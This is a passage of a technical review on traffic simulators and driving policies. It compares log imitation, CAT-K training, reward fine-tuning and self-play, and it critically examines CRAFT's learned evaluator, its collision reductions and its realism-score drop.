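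The larger gain with the misleading symbol makes sense, because players have no reason to look at it. But gaze can only direct a policy to a cause that the sensors recorded, such as a pedestrian in a cluttered street, and not to a mattress they missed. Driving logs also contain no gaze data for surrounding drivers. An eye tracker on a human driver in the logging vehicle might help in a smaller way. If the driver stared at a spot that looked empty in the log and then braked, developers would have reason to suspect that the log was incomplete.

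In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) blame causal confusion mainly on noise in the recorded paths, such as personal driving style and small steering errors. They replace part of the recorded path with information from the car's perception software. The software finds the centrelines of the current and neighbouring lanes and selects the one closest to the end of the recorded path as the target. It then shifts recorded points onto that centreline if they are close enough to it. Training also penalises the planner if its path would overlap another road user's predicted position.

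They tested the method on Bench2Drive's short CARLA routes. The planner completed 48.64% of the routes without a collision or other offence, compared with 15.00% for VAD, an existing planner with a similar design. Its driving score was higher than VAD's (78.08 against 42.35), but its smoothness score was lower (12.37 against 46.01). The table shows what each change contributed in two kinds of scenario.

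| Training signal | Average distance from recorded path | Success when merging | Success when overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 m | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| With centreline targets | 0.78 m | 24.4% | 26.3% |
| With lane choice as well | 0.75 m | 23.8% | 44.4% |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.77 m | 35.0% | 73.3% |
| The three new signals without the imitation loss | 2.89 m | 31.3% | 35.6% |

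The version in the last row strayed more than three times as far from the recorded paths as the pure imitator but succeeded more than twice as often on average. It still depended partly on the demonstrations, because the recorded path determines the target lane.

None of this removes an unexplained stop. The centreline target keeps the recording's timing, although Huang and colleagues describe it as free of timing, because their formula finds a centreline point for every recorded moment. If a braking car is 10, 14 and 16 m along the road at successive half-seconds and has drifted 0.3 m to the right, the new target is still at about 10, 14 and 16 m, but without the drift. The method therefore corrects the steering but not the braking. The overlap penalty covers only road users that the perception software has detected, so it doesn't apply to the mattress.

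Sometimes the log contains the cause, but only after the point where the policy has to predict its effect. A planner often learns to predict the next few seconds of driving, so if a light is about to turn green, the recorded path shows the car moving off while the current image still shows red. Chang, Kim and colleagues, in *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, look for the moment when a light turns green or a stationary car switches from steady braking to acceleration. Their software relabels a fixed interval before that moment with full braking and an unchanged position.

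They trained a planner with and without the new labels on about 2.6 million frames from MORAI, a simulator of Korean roads, and ran each version three times in ten scenarios. With the new labels, the average driving score rose from 72.99 to 87.18, and the score improved in every scenario. The original planner sometimes tried to set off while the light was still red.

Relabelling works here because the log contains the event and its time. The grey car's log never shows the mattress, so the software has no event to search for. If the logging vehicle had continued over the brow, a similar search might have found the mattress in a later frame, and developers could have added it to the earlier context. Relabelling would also help token-based simulators less than planners, because the simulators' training targets extend only half a second ahead.

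### Practising close to the log

The clone also needs training to recover from its own mistakes. CAT-K, which Zhang and colleagues used to train the simulator of the same name, provides this training without an expert. The difficulty is that a rollout can depart from the recording for good reasons. If the recorded car turned left and the simulated one drives straight, steering back towards the left turn would be bad driving.

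CAT-K therefore keeps each rollout close to the log. At every half-second, the program takes the $K$ movement tokens with the highest probabilities, normally 32, and follows the one that ends nearest to the recorded car. The training target is the token from the whole vocabulary $V$ that would end nearest:

$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top }K} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big),\qquad \hat c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,V} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big).$$

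Here $f(s_t,c)$ is the position token $c$ leads to from the simulated state $s_t$, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the next recorded position, and $d$ is the distance between them. The simulated car moves by $c_t$, while training raises the probability of $\hat c_t$. With $K=1$, the rollout always follows the policy's most probable token. If $K$ covers the whole vocabulary, the method is the same as ordinary cloning.

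On the sample of 880 Waymo scenes, this training raised the realism score from 0.7581 to 0.7616. Drawing at random from the five most probable tokens during training, with the same kind of target, lowered the score to 0.6478. On the public leaderboard, the CAT-K model scored 0.7702 and the original SMART model of the same size scored 0.7591, but careful tuning alone raised plain cloning to 0.7671. The method also reduced a planner's collision rate from 5.7% to 4.2%.

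These gains come from better recovery, which here means returning to the recorded path. In an invented example, the grey car covers 5 m per half-second, then slows to 4.5 m and 4 m in the next two steps. If the simulated car still covers 5 m in the first of those steps, it ends up half a metre ahead of the recording. Its target for the second step is then 3.5 m, so training teaches it to brake harder than the real driver did, on a road that looks clear.

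CAT-K also preserves the policy's tendency to treat its own braking as evidence of an obstacle. Training on a policy's own trajectories can remove that tendency when an expert supplies the answers. In a CAT-K rollout, however, the recorded position determines which of the 32 likely tokens the car follows. If those tokens include both braking and driving on, the simulated car brakes when the recorded driver did. Braking in its history therefore still indicates a hidden obstacle, and the policy can lower its training loss by learning this.

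### Rewards for whole rollouts

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) adds rewards to this process. Its simulator, SMART-R1, starts from a CAT-K model, produces rollouts and scores each one for realism. Training makes the movements in a rollout more probable if its score is above 0.77 and less probable if it is below. A penalty keeps the policy close to the earlier model, and a final round of CAT-K training brings it back towards the logged behaviour.

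SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on the 2025 leaderboard, compared with 0.7846 for CAT-K. In a smaller test, the reward stage raised the score from 0.7734 to 0.7740 with a threshold of 0.77. The score was 0.7735 with a threshold of 0.76 and 0.7727 with 0.78, so a small change in the threshold removed nearly all of the gain or left the score lower than before the reward stage.

Collisions and leaving the road account for half of the realism score's weight. Recorded cars seldom do either, so this half works much like an ordinary safety penalty. But the score is also higher when speeds and accelerations resemble the recorded ones, which is why the needless stop described earlier scored higher than driving on. Both scored below 0.77, so this training would discourage both, but it would discourage driving on more strongly.

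*Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) presents R1Sim, which gives rewards for individual tokens based on safety and realism. It rates each rollout relative to others in the same group and explores more when the network's next-token prediction is uncertain. Its collision rate in the failure counts given earlier was about the same as CAT-K's.

A reward that does not depend on the log can work against an unexplained action. Let $p(a\mid x)$ be the log-trained policy, $r(x,a)$ the reward for action $a$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for departing from the log-trained policy. For a single decision, the best compromise between the two is

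$$\pi^{*}(a\mid x)\propto p(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

In the worked example, the braking rate falls from 5.45% to the correct 1% if the reward for braking is $1.74\beta$ lower than the reward for driving on. If it is $3\beta$ lower, the rate drops to 0.29%, and the simulated drivers brake less often than real ones. If the two rewards are equal, the rate stays at 5.45%. To choose the right reward, the developer has to know how often people brake on clear roads, and so supplies the missing information.

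A collision penalty makes this difference only in some situations. If another car is close behind, a needless stop may cause a crash, so the penalty makes stopping less likely. On an empty road, a needless stop causes no crash, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. The penalty may even encourage slow driving, since slower cars have more time to avoid each other. The penalty that improved cloned planners in *IGDrivSim* has the same limitation. A developer could also penalise stops that have no visible reason, using rules like those CRAFT applies during simulation, but the rules would have to allow for drivers who slow down before a hill crest that hides the road ahead.

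### Learning without demonstrations

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulation. At first the cars move at random and crash, but training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more probable. The policy doesn't imitate a recorded driver, so it has no unexplained braking to copy, and anything a simulated car needs to brake for is in the simulation.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a driving policy by self-play in scenes from the Waymo dataset. Each car starts where a recorded car started and has nine seconds to reach the place where that car's recording ended. It earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. Its input covers the road within 50 m and contains no history. The researchers trained the policy on one GPU for a day, then ran it in 10,000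 new scenes. On average, 99.81% of the cars in a scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. At least one car failed in about 9% of the scenes. The simulation had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and the researchers say it is unclear how closely the cars resemble human drivers.

Goals taken from the log can still cause an unexplained stop. If the grey car's recording ended where it had stopped for the mattress, the simulated car would have to drive to that spot. It wouldn't block the road in this experiment, because cars disappear when they reach their goals. In a simulator that kept it there, other cars would encounter it stopped on an empty road, much as in the failures of log-trained simulators.

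Scenes built from logs also lack everything the logging vehicle missed. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) trains a driving policy with rewards in simulations built from nuPlan logs, which supply the scenes and goals but no driving to imitate. A camera-based planner that learned from this policy scored 95.3 on NAVSIMv1, a planning benchmark on which the recorded human driver scores 94.8. If a road user appears late in a recording, the software adds it only while the policy's car is within 5 m of the logging vehicle's recorded position and facing nearly the same way. Because such road users can be missing, a policy trained in these simulations may learn too little caution about what it can't see.

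Pictura, a simulator from Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), addresses this by giving every driver a limited view. The simulator draws what four cameras on each car would capture, using plain shapes at a resolution of 96 by 54 pixels, and walls and parked cars can hide other road users. The researchers trained a policy called Alberti on maps from CARLA for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km of driving. They compared it with a second policy that received exact positions and speeds, even for hidden road users.

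On the CARLA maps, Alberti did somewhat worse than the policy with full information. In medium traffic, its at-fault collision rate was 0.060, compared with 0.043 for the other policy. Its red-light violation rate was 0.058, compared with 0.009, perhaps because a traffic light covers only a few pixels. On Waymo street layouts that neither policy had seen, Alberti had a lower collision rate, 0.006 compared with 0.015. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the drawings, which make streets from the two sources look alike.

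To find out what each policy reacted to, researchers removed one nearby road user at a time from simulated scenes, 88,000 times in all. Removing a fully hidden road user had no effect on Alberti's probability of braking, but it did affect that of the policy with full information. Alberti also approached blind corners more slowly, whether or not a car was hidden behind them. The other policy sped up when the road behind the corner was empty.

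Alberti is cautious before blind corners, unlike the clone of an expert that could see everything. Caution helps in Pictura because some corners do hide a car and the policy cannot tell which. The right amount of caution now depends on how often the simulation hides something, which its developers control, rather than on gaps in a recording. If all the drivers in a traffic simulator learned this way, an empty patch of road in a driver's view could mean the same thing in training and in use.

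Training a large network on images takes a lot of computation, so Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a small policy with full information through self-play and used it to teach a camera-based one. The student drives every car, and the teacher demonstrates how to continue from each state the student reaches. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from real streets, the student scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same planner trained by cloning human driving. The difference was smaller with a stronger planner that chooses among several paths, 38.5 compared with 35.7.

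The teacher can react to road users that the student can't see, so its answers may include unexplained stops like that of the expert who braked for a hidden fire truck. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their world of boxes and lines leaves out debris. A policy trained there has never encountered a mattress, so it won't stop for one that isn't there but may also fail to stop for a real one.

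### Conventions that the rewards leave open

Rewarding safety and progress doesn't always teach a policy the rules that human traffic depends on. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. The rewards covered progress along the route, collisions, leaving the road, red lights and smooth driving, but not giving way.

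The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car facing a give-way line on a side road. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the main-road car let the other go first. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one case. Giving priority to either road prevents crashes if everybody follows the same convention, and the reward doesn't favour one convention over the other. A planner tested in this traffic would meet main-road drivers who often wait for cars they have priority over.

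The policy also behaved inconsistently at crosswalks. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians who were waiting to cross. It stopped for 14% of those already crossing, passed behind 71% and drove in front of the remaining 15%.

The training simulation penalized a car for running a red light when it crossed a line across its own lane, so some cars avoided the penalty by going around the line through the oncoming lane. This behavior accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in CARLA. Most of the others arose because CARLA counts violations differently from the training simulation. The policies did learn some conventions without a specific reward, such as moving to the correct lane before a turn, which they did in 127 of 128 tests.

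These failures may not be typical of self-play. Gigaflow, an earlier system with a network about ten times larger, ran very few red lights in the same benchmarks, although Sisask and colleagues believe its traffic-light rewards were similar. They suggest using larger networks and training for longer, making rewards more explicit, or using human driving data for behaviour that is hard to define. They have not found a general formula for whether a car gave way.

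Adding human data means training on incomplete logs again, but the formula for combining rewards with a log-trained policy suggests how rewards and logs could work together. If two conventions earn the same reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for both, so the trained policy follows each as often as the log-trained policy does. If recorded drivers on side roads give way 95% of the time, the trained policy does too. A penalty for delay gives a needless stop a smaller factor than driving on, so the policy stops needlessly less often. This calculation covers one decision by one driver, and real encounters involve several. None of the self-play studies described here measured unexplained stops, so the benefit remains a prediction.

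### Data, rewards and simulation

| Approach | Data | Rewards or rules | Simulation during training | Effect on an unexplained stop in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Demonstrations with eye tracking | None | None | Remains |
| Perceived lanes and predicted motion | Demonstrations and labels for perception | Lane choice and overlap | None | Remains |
| Relabelling | Demonstrations that include the event | Rules for detecting events | None | Remains if the cause never appears |
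| CAT-K | Driving logs | None | Short rollouts near the log | Remains, sometimes with harder braking |
| Rewards after cloning | Driving logs | Realism or safety | Free rollouts | Weaker where the reward opposes it |
| Self-play | Maps, starting points and goals | Everything the policy should learn | Up to billions of steps | Not copied, unless it determines a goal |

Self-play needs far more simulated driving than the other methods, but this is no longer a great obstacle. Cornelisse and colleagues needed one GPU for a day, while ten rounds of CAT-K training took eight GPUs about 26 hours. Writing the rewards is harder. A policy cloned from the logs learns the custom of giving way on side roads, though it also copies stops for objects the logs don't show, such as a mattress. With self-play, the developer has to specify the custom or find human data that shows it.

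## Can a learned check correct the simulator while it runs?

Developers can also leave a trained simulator unchanged and change how the program chooses among the movements it proposes. CRAFT, which Wang and colleagues developed to counter the failures described earlier, does this with a second network, the evaluator, which scores each proposed movement before the simulated road user makes it. The evaluator's training labels come from rules that define bad driving, so it doesn't learn why the recorded drivers braked.

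### Training the evaluator

Wang and colleagues trained the evaluator on the CAT-K rollouts described earlier, 32 from each of 15,000 starting scenes. Software had labelled every road user at every step. The label $y$ is 1 if the behaviour passed all six checks in the table and 0 if it failed any.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Hitting another road user or coming dangerously close | 38.2% |
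| Abnormal stop | Braking to a standstill with no blocking vehicle, red light or sharp turn ahead | 27.1% |
| Signal violation | Running a red light or standing still at a green one | 15.1% |
| Leaving the road | Crossing the edge of the mapped road | 12.1% |
| Jitter | Moving back and forth unnaturally | 5.0% |
| Wrong-way driving | Heading in a very different direction from the lane | 2.5% |

The evaluator reuses CAT-K's scene encoder, which turns the map and tracks into numerical features. A small added network converts these features into a score $R_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1 for road user $i$ at step $t$, where a higher score means better behaviour. Training adjusts only the added network, using three losses.

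The label loss penalises scores that disagree with the labels. Let $q_{i,t}$ equal the score $R_{i,t}$ where the label is 1, and $1-R_{i,t}$ where the label is 0. Averaged over all $n$ labelled steps, the loss is

$$L_{\text{label}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,t}\log q_{i,t}.$$

The within-rollout loss compares a stretch of normal driving with a later stretch in which the same road user fails a check:

$$L_{\text{within}}=\max\big(0,\;\bar R_{\text{bad}}-\bar R_{\text{good}}+0.5\big).$$

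Here $\bar R$ is the average score over a stretch. If the good stretch averages 0.8 and the bad one 0.6, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero when the good stretch averages at least 0.5 higher than the bad one.

The between-rollout loss compares two futures of the same scene. A car may stop on a clear road in one future and drive on in the other, for example. If $R^{+}$ is the score for the better behaviour and $R^{-}$ the score for the worse one at the same step, the loss is

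$$L_{\text{between}}=-\log\frac{e^{R^{+}}}{e^{R^{+}}+e^{R^{-}}}.$$

It falls as the better behaviour's lead grows. Training averages the last two losses over many such pairs and minimises the weighted sum

$$L=0.5\,L_{\text{label}}+1.5\,L_{\text{within}}+1.0\,L_{\text{between}}.$$

### Changing the next movement

At every half-second step, CAT-K proposes its 32 most probable tokens for each road user. The program works out where each candidate $a$ would lead, and the evaluator gives it a score $R(a)$. CRAFT then combines this score with CAT-K's original probability $p(a)$, called the prior:

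$$p_{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{b} p(b)\,e^{\beta R(b)}}.$$

The sum covers all the candidates, and Wang and colleagues set $\beta=2$. Here is an invented step with three candidates.

| Movement | Prior | Score | Prior × $e^{2R}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.733 | 0.39 |
| Coast | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.547 | 0.29 |
| Keep speed | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.605 | 0.32 |

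Braking is still the most likely movement, but keeping speed is now more than three times as likely as before.

The formula has the same form as the one for combining rewards with a log-trained policy. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which studies how to correct models while they generate output, derives this kind of reweighting from the same tradeoff between increasing a reward and staying close to the original model. In CRAFT, a larger $\beta$ gives the score more influence, but in the earlier formula it kept the policy closer to the log.

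Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the check can change the odds between two movements by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. In the mattress example, the clone brakes on 5.45% of apparently clear roads. If the evaluator gave braking a score of 0 and continuing to drive a score of 1, the rate would fall to 0.77%, slightly below the correct 1%. A score difference of 0.87 would give 1%.

The correction is weaker once the clone has started to brake. After one braking action, the clone with memory has a 74% probability of braking again, and the strongest possible correction lowers this only to 28%. After two, the same correction lowers the probability from 90% to 54%. The evaluator therefore has to act early. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the evaluator's score fell below 0.5 at least one second before the abnormal behaviour in 48.7% of cases, and at least two seconds before in 17.7%.

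Road users also affect each other, and ten road users with 32 candidate movements each have about $10^{15}$ possible combinations. CRAFT builds only 32 trial scenes per step, each with one candidate movement for every road user. The score for a car's movement therefore depends on what the others do in that trial scene. For example, two cars approaching a merge could each get a high score for driving on because the other brakes in that trial scene. Each car's movement is then chosen separately, so both might drive on. Wang and colleagues argue that within half a second, whether a serious error occurs depends mostly on the road user's own movement.

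### When the right movement is not a candidate

CRAFT can't choose a movement that CAT-K didn't propose. A token outside the 32 candidates has a probability of zero in that step, and even a perfect score leaves it there:

$$0\times e^{2\times 1}=0.$$

This explains why CRAFT failed in the T-junction scene described earlier, where the candidates didn't include the tokens for completing the turn. The evaluator could only favour the safest of the available movements, so the car slowed down unexpectedly, much as it had without CRAFT. *Best-of-Tails* states more generally that correcting a model's output in this way works only if the model already gives good outputs a reasonable probability.

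A longer list of candidates would help only a little. If the right movement had a prior probability of 1% and a score of 1 while all the others scored 0, its probability would rise to only 6.9%. A longer list also lets in more bad movements. CRAFT produced collisions in 17.2% of scenes with 64 candidates, compared with 10.8% for 32. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the list only when necessary, or improving the simulator's own probabilities.

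### Fewer collisions and violations

The table shows the share of the 880 test scenes with at least one event of each kind. In the third row, the program applied the labelling rules directly to the candidate movements, without a trained evaluator.

| Method | Collision | Vehicle leaves the road | Signal violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 5.2% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| CAT-K | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
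| CAT-K with rules applied directly | 15.5% | 20.3% | 36.7% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 10.8% | 16.6% | 26.6% |
| SMART | 15.1% | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| SMART with CRAFT | 11.9% | 17.1% | 25.9% |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report a 31.2% reduction in collisions and a 33.2% reduction in traffic violations, but these figures come from different simulators. For CAT-K, collisions fell by 31.2% and violations by about 27%. For SMART, collisions fell by about 21% and violations by 33.2%.

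CRAFT closed nearly half of the gap in collisions between CAT-K and log replay, and almost two-thirds of the gap in signal violations. The drop in CAT-K's collisions is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The collision rate fell less under Waymo's evaluator, which counts road users instead of scenes, going from 4.7% to 3.9%. Red-light running fell from 3.5% to 2.3%.

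Applying the rules directly had almost no effect. A rule usually lowers a movement's score only once a violation has occurred, and most half-second movements don't complete one. If all the candidate movements pass, they get the same score and their probabilities don't change. The trained evaluator can give a lower score to a movement that leads towards a violation.

CRAFT is also faster than the direct rules, taking 76.75 milliseconds compared with 491.77. Ordinary sampling took 2.15 milliseconds, so CRAFT is about 36 times slower than that, which matters to a developer who runs millions of scenes. But it does not require retraining the simulator.

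### What the improvement depends on

Wang and colleagues also changed CRAFT one part at a time, using CAT-K as the simulator.

| Version | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a signal violation |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-K alone | 15.7% | 36.5% |
| Full CRAFT | 10.8% | 26.6% |
| Evaluator trained on logs, label loss only | 19.9% | 38.7% |
| Evaluator trained on rollouts, label loss only | 15.0% | 36.1% |
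| With the within-rollout loss added | 14.4% | 32.8% |
| With the between-rollout loss added instead | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Full CRAFT, half the training data | 15.9% | 34.3% |
| Full CRAFT, 10% of the training data | 19.4% | 41.0% |
| Full CRAFT, $\beta=0.2$ | 15.3% | 35.3% |
| Full CRAFT, $\beta=5$ | 14.3% | 32.1% |
| Full CRAFT, $\beta=20$ | 31.1% | 42.4% |

An evaluator trained on logs made the simulator worse. Logs contain few examples of bad driving, and Wang and colleagues point out that many failures appear only when the simulator continues from its own earlier movements. But training the evaluator on these rollouts barely helped until they added the losses that compare good and bad behaviour. The between-rollout loss had the larger effect, probably because it resembles the evaluator's task of ranking alternative movements from the same situation during simulation.

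Wang and colleagues describe CRAFT as robust to changes in its settings, but their figures don't support this well. With half the training data, it reduced signal violations but not collisions. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 removed most of the reduction in collisions, and at 20 the collision rate was nearly double CAT-K's original rate. The evaluator makes mistakes, and a large $\beta$ makes the simulator follow them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies this problem, known as overoptimisation, which arises when the estimated reward differs from the true one.

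CRAFT's benefit also depends on the number of candidates. It reduced the share of scenes with collisions by 4.9 percentage points with the 32 candidates used in the main results, but by 2.2 points with 64 and 1.8 points with 16. With 16, CAT-K alone already had collisions in only 13.9% of scenes, and CRAFT lowered this to 12.1%. The main results use the best values tested for both $\beta$ and the number of candidates, apparently on the same scenes, so the benefit may be smaller on new scenes.

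### How the realism score works

CRAFT improved safety but lowered the realism score, from 0.7647 to 0.7189 on CAT-K. The score estimates how probable the recorded future is under 32 rollouts of the same scene. For each road user, the software measures features such as speed in all the rollouts and sorts the values into a histogram. It then looks up the probability $p_t$ that the histogram gives to the recorded value at each step $t$. The score for one feature is

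$$m=\exp\left(\frac{\sum_t v_t\log p_t}{\sum_t v_t}\right),$$

where $v_t$ is 1 if the log has a valid measurement at that step and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a recorded track has only two valid steps, and the histogram gives its speeds there probabilities of 40% and 10%. The speed score is then $\sqrt{0.4\times0.1}=0.2$.

The software scores collisions differently, because it checks only whether a rollout contains at least one. If the recorded car didn't collide but the simulated car collides in 3 of the 32 rollouts, the collision score is about 29/32, or 0.91.

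The total is a weighted average. Pei and colleagues list the 2025 weights as 0.25 each for collisions and leaving the road, 0.10 each for distance to the nearest road user and time to collision, and 0.05 each for the other six features (four measures of speed and acceleration, distance to the road edge, and red-light running). The table shows how the groups of features changed.

| Group of features | Weight | CAT-K | CAT-K with CRAFT |
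|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.20 | 0.4588 | 0.3420 |
| Interactions | 0.45 | 0.7993 | 0.7583 |
| Map and signals | 0.35 | 0.8950 | 0.8437 |
| Total as reported | 1.00 | 0.7647 | 0.7189 |
| Total calculated from the groups | 1.00 | 0.7647 | 0.7049 |

The reported realism total for CAT-K with CRAFT doesn't match its group scores. The total for SMART with CRAFT is off by less, and the totals for the methods without CRAFT match closely. If the group scores are correct, CRAFT lowered CAT-K's realism by 0.06 rather than 0.046.

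Both drops are large for this benchmark, where the eight leading simulators that Pei and colleagues compare on the public leaderboard score within 0.0044 of each other, from 0.7814 to 0.7858.

### Does the score penalise better driving?

Wang and colleagues reply that the realism score gives higher marks to simulators that copy the log, including reactions whose causes the log omits. A simulator that no longer copies those reactions drives more sensibly but assigns the recording a lower probability. Their evidence is the mid-road stop described earlier, which scored higher than driving on.

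Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the official description of the challenge, acknowledges that each starting scene has only one recorded future, even though the road users could have acted differently. When a simulator is compared with that recording, a lower score on a single scene may only mean that it produced another reasonable future.

The score also has known problems with rating safe driving. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found that exact copies of recorded tracks scored 0.82 in scenes without collisions or road departures. On 5,000 ordinary scenes, a hypothetical driver who copied the recording but never collided or left the road scored only 0.72.

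The main reason is errors in the data. In the ordinary scenes, 4.2% of the recorded tracks contained a collision and 16.3% a road departure, nearly all of them probably false. A simulator loses points when it doesn't reproduce these events. Collisions and road departures each count for a quarter of the score, so missing them would lower it by about 0.05 on average. The difference between the two sets of scenes therefore probably explains part of the gap from 0.82 to 0.72.

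Cornelisse also added artificial collisions to the exact copies. One collision in every rollout lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but a collision at every step of a single rollout hardly changed it. The score is therefore a poor measure of how serious a simulator's failures are.

Other researchers have found that a more realistic policy is not always safer. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites Cornelisse's figures to explain why it uses a different main measure for a method that suppresses collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a SMART model with CAT-K's extra training scored 0.755 for realism, while a self-play policy that collided less often scored 0.725.

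These weaknesses don't explain most of CRAFT's drop. The false events affect the scores for collisions and leaving the road, but CRAFT's largest drop was in the motion group, which measures neither. Nor did CRAFT's score drop because its traffic was safer than the recorded traffic, since 2.46% of moving road users collided in its rollouts, compared with 0.56% in the recordings.

The distance between simulated and recorded positions also counts against Wang and colleagues' explanation. Averaged over all 32 rollouts, it was 3.88 m for CAT-K and 3.55 m with CRAFT, so CRAFT's road users stayed closer to the recording even though CRAFT's realism score was lower.

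### Less variety between rollouts

The lower score more likely comes from a loss of variety. Wang and colleagues also report the average distance between the recording and the closest of the 32 rollouts.

| Method | All 32 rollouts | Closest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | 3.88 m | 1.99 m |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 3.55 m | 3.34 m |

CAT-K's best rollout is about half as far from the recording as its average one, but with CRAFT the two distances are almost equal. The 32 rollouts must therefore be much more alike with CRAFT, at least in how far they are from the recording.

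Less variety among rollouts would lower the realism score, because a narrow histogram gives a low probability to any recorded value outside it. Montali and colleagues found that 32 different rollouts from a motion-prediction model scored 11% higher than 32 identical ones. Zhang and colleagues report that CAT-K needs enough candidate tokens to score well, and they used 48 in their leaderboard entry. More candidates allow more variety, but in Wang and colleagues' tests they also led to more collisions.

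CRAFT's formula doesn't obviously explain the loss of variety. With $\beta=2$, it can only shift the odds moderately, and in the invented step it made the three choices more even. The loss might come from small changes adding up over 16 successive steps, or from a difference between the program and the published formula. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the small difference between the two distances.

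Their other measurements are consistent with this loss, because a simulator can match the overall distribution of speeds while producing nearly the same future each time it starts from a particular scene. Across all the simulated scenes, CRAFT's distribution of speeds was slightly closer to the logs than CAT-K's. Its distribution of turning speeds was also closer, but its distances between neighbouring road users were less realistic.

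A developer testing a planner needs the simulated futures to vary. At a merge, the other car may yield or speed up, and a safe planner has to handle both. If the simulated car yields in all 32 rollouts, the developer can't see how the planner handles a car that doesn't yield.

### Choosing among finished rollouts

A simpler way to use the rules or the evaluator is to select among uncorrected rollouts, as in the test mentioned earlier, where the program kept the best 32 of 64 CAT-K rollouts.

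| Method | Collision | Signal violation | Realism | Closest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | 15.7% | 36.5% | 0.7647 | 1.99 m |
| Best 32 by the rules | 12.8% | 34.3% | 0.7663 | 1.95 m |
| Best 32 by the evaluator | 13.9% | 34.0% | 0.7654 | 1.98 m |
| CRAFT | 10.8% | 26.6% | 0.7189 | 3.34 m |

Ranking by the rules achieved about three-fifths of CRAFT's reduction in collisions and slightly increased realism, so reducing collisions doesn't have to reduce realism. For signal violations, though, ranking achieved less than a quarter of CRAFT's reduction. If a car runs a red light in nearly all of the 64 rollouts, choosing among them can't correct it, but CRAFT can intervene before the car reaches the stop line.

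Some of the improvement from ranking by the rules is automatic, because the program discards rollouts that fail checks similar to those in the test. Ranking also requires twice as many rollouts.

Montali and colleagues warn that when a developer tests a planner, discarding rollouts that contain a collision can also remove crashes the planner caused, which makes it look safer than it is. Real traffic includes distracted drivers, and a poor planner should sometimes collide with them in simulation. CRAFT's guidance could also make a planner look too safe if simulated cars always made room for the planner's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested CRAFT without a separate planner, so their results don't show whether this happens.

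### Training and testing with similar rules

The evaluator learned to avoid collisions, road departures and signal violations, the same failures that Wang and colleagues count in their tests. This overlap between training and testing does little harm for collisions, because any useful simulator should produce few false crashes. It is more of a problem for failures whose definition is doubtful.

Both the labels and the test treat a car standing at a green light as a violation, which can include a car waiting in a queue behind others. A simulator can improve its result by making such cars move sooner, whether or not real drivers would. CRAFT also improved on Waymo's narrower check for red-light running, which avoids this problem.

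The signal checks may also use incomplete logs. Xintao Yan and colleagues found that most signal states in the Waymo dataset were missing or unknown, and they published corrected states. Yan is also CRAFT's corresponding author, but the description of CRAFT doesn't specify which version the researchers used. If they used the original states, the evaluator could learn to give some correct driving low scores.

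There is no separate test result for abnormal stops, the failure most closely connected with missing context, either with or without CRAFT. Wang and colleagues report that abnormal behaviour of all kinds was 23.79% less common at the end of a rollout with CRAFT, but fewer collisions alone could lower that overall rate substantially. The direct evidence on abnormal stops is a few selected scenes, including the T-junction where CRAFT failed.

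Researchers could measure the effect on stops by showing human judges short clips from both simulators without saying which simulator produced each clip. The judges would decide whether each stop had a visible reason, including reasons the automatic rule ignores, such as a pedestrian on a crosswalk. This would also keep the test separate from the rules used to train the evaluator.

### What the complete scene contains

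Wang and colleagues say that the evaluator judges behaviour in the "complete scene context", meaning everything in the simulation. CAT-K receives the same information when it runs, and the evaluator uses CAT-K's scene encoder, which learned from incomplete logs. The evaluator has no additional information about the street, so its advantage has to come from its training examples and labels.

Those examples do resolve the ambiguity when a road looks clear. In the evaluator's training scenes, such a road has no obstacles, and the rules label a needless stop on it as bad. The evaluator can therefore learn that the vehicle should keep driving when the road looks clear, even though CAT-K learned from logs in which drivers sometimes braked on such roads.

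A simulated scene still leaves out road users whom the logging vehicle missed or first detected after the starting point. If the real driver slowed for one of them, driving on may be correct in the simulation even though it would have been dangerous on the street.

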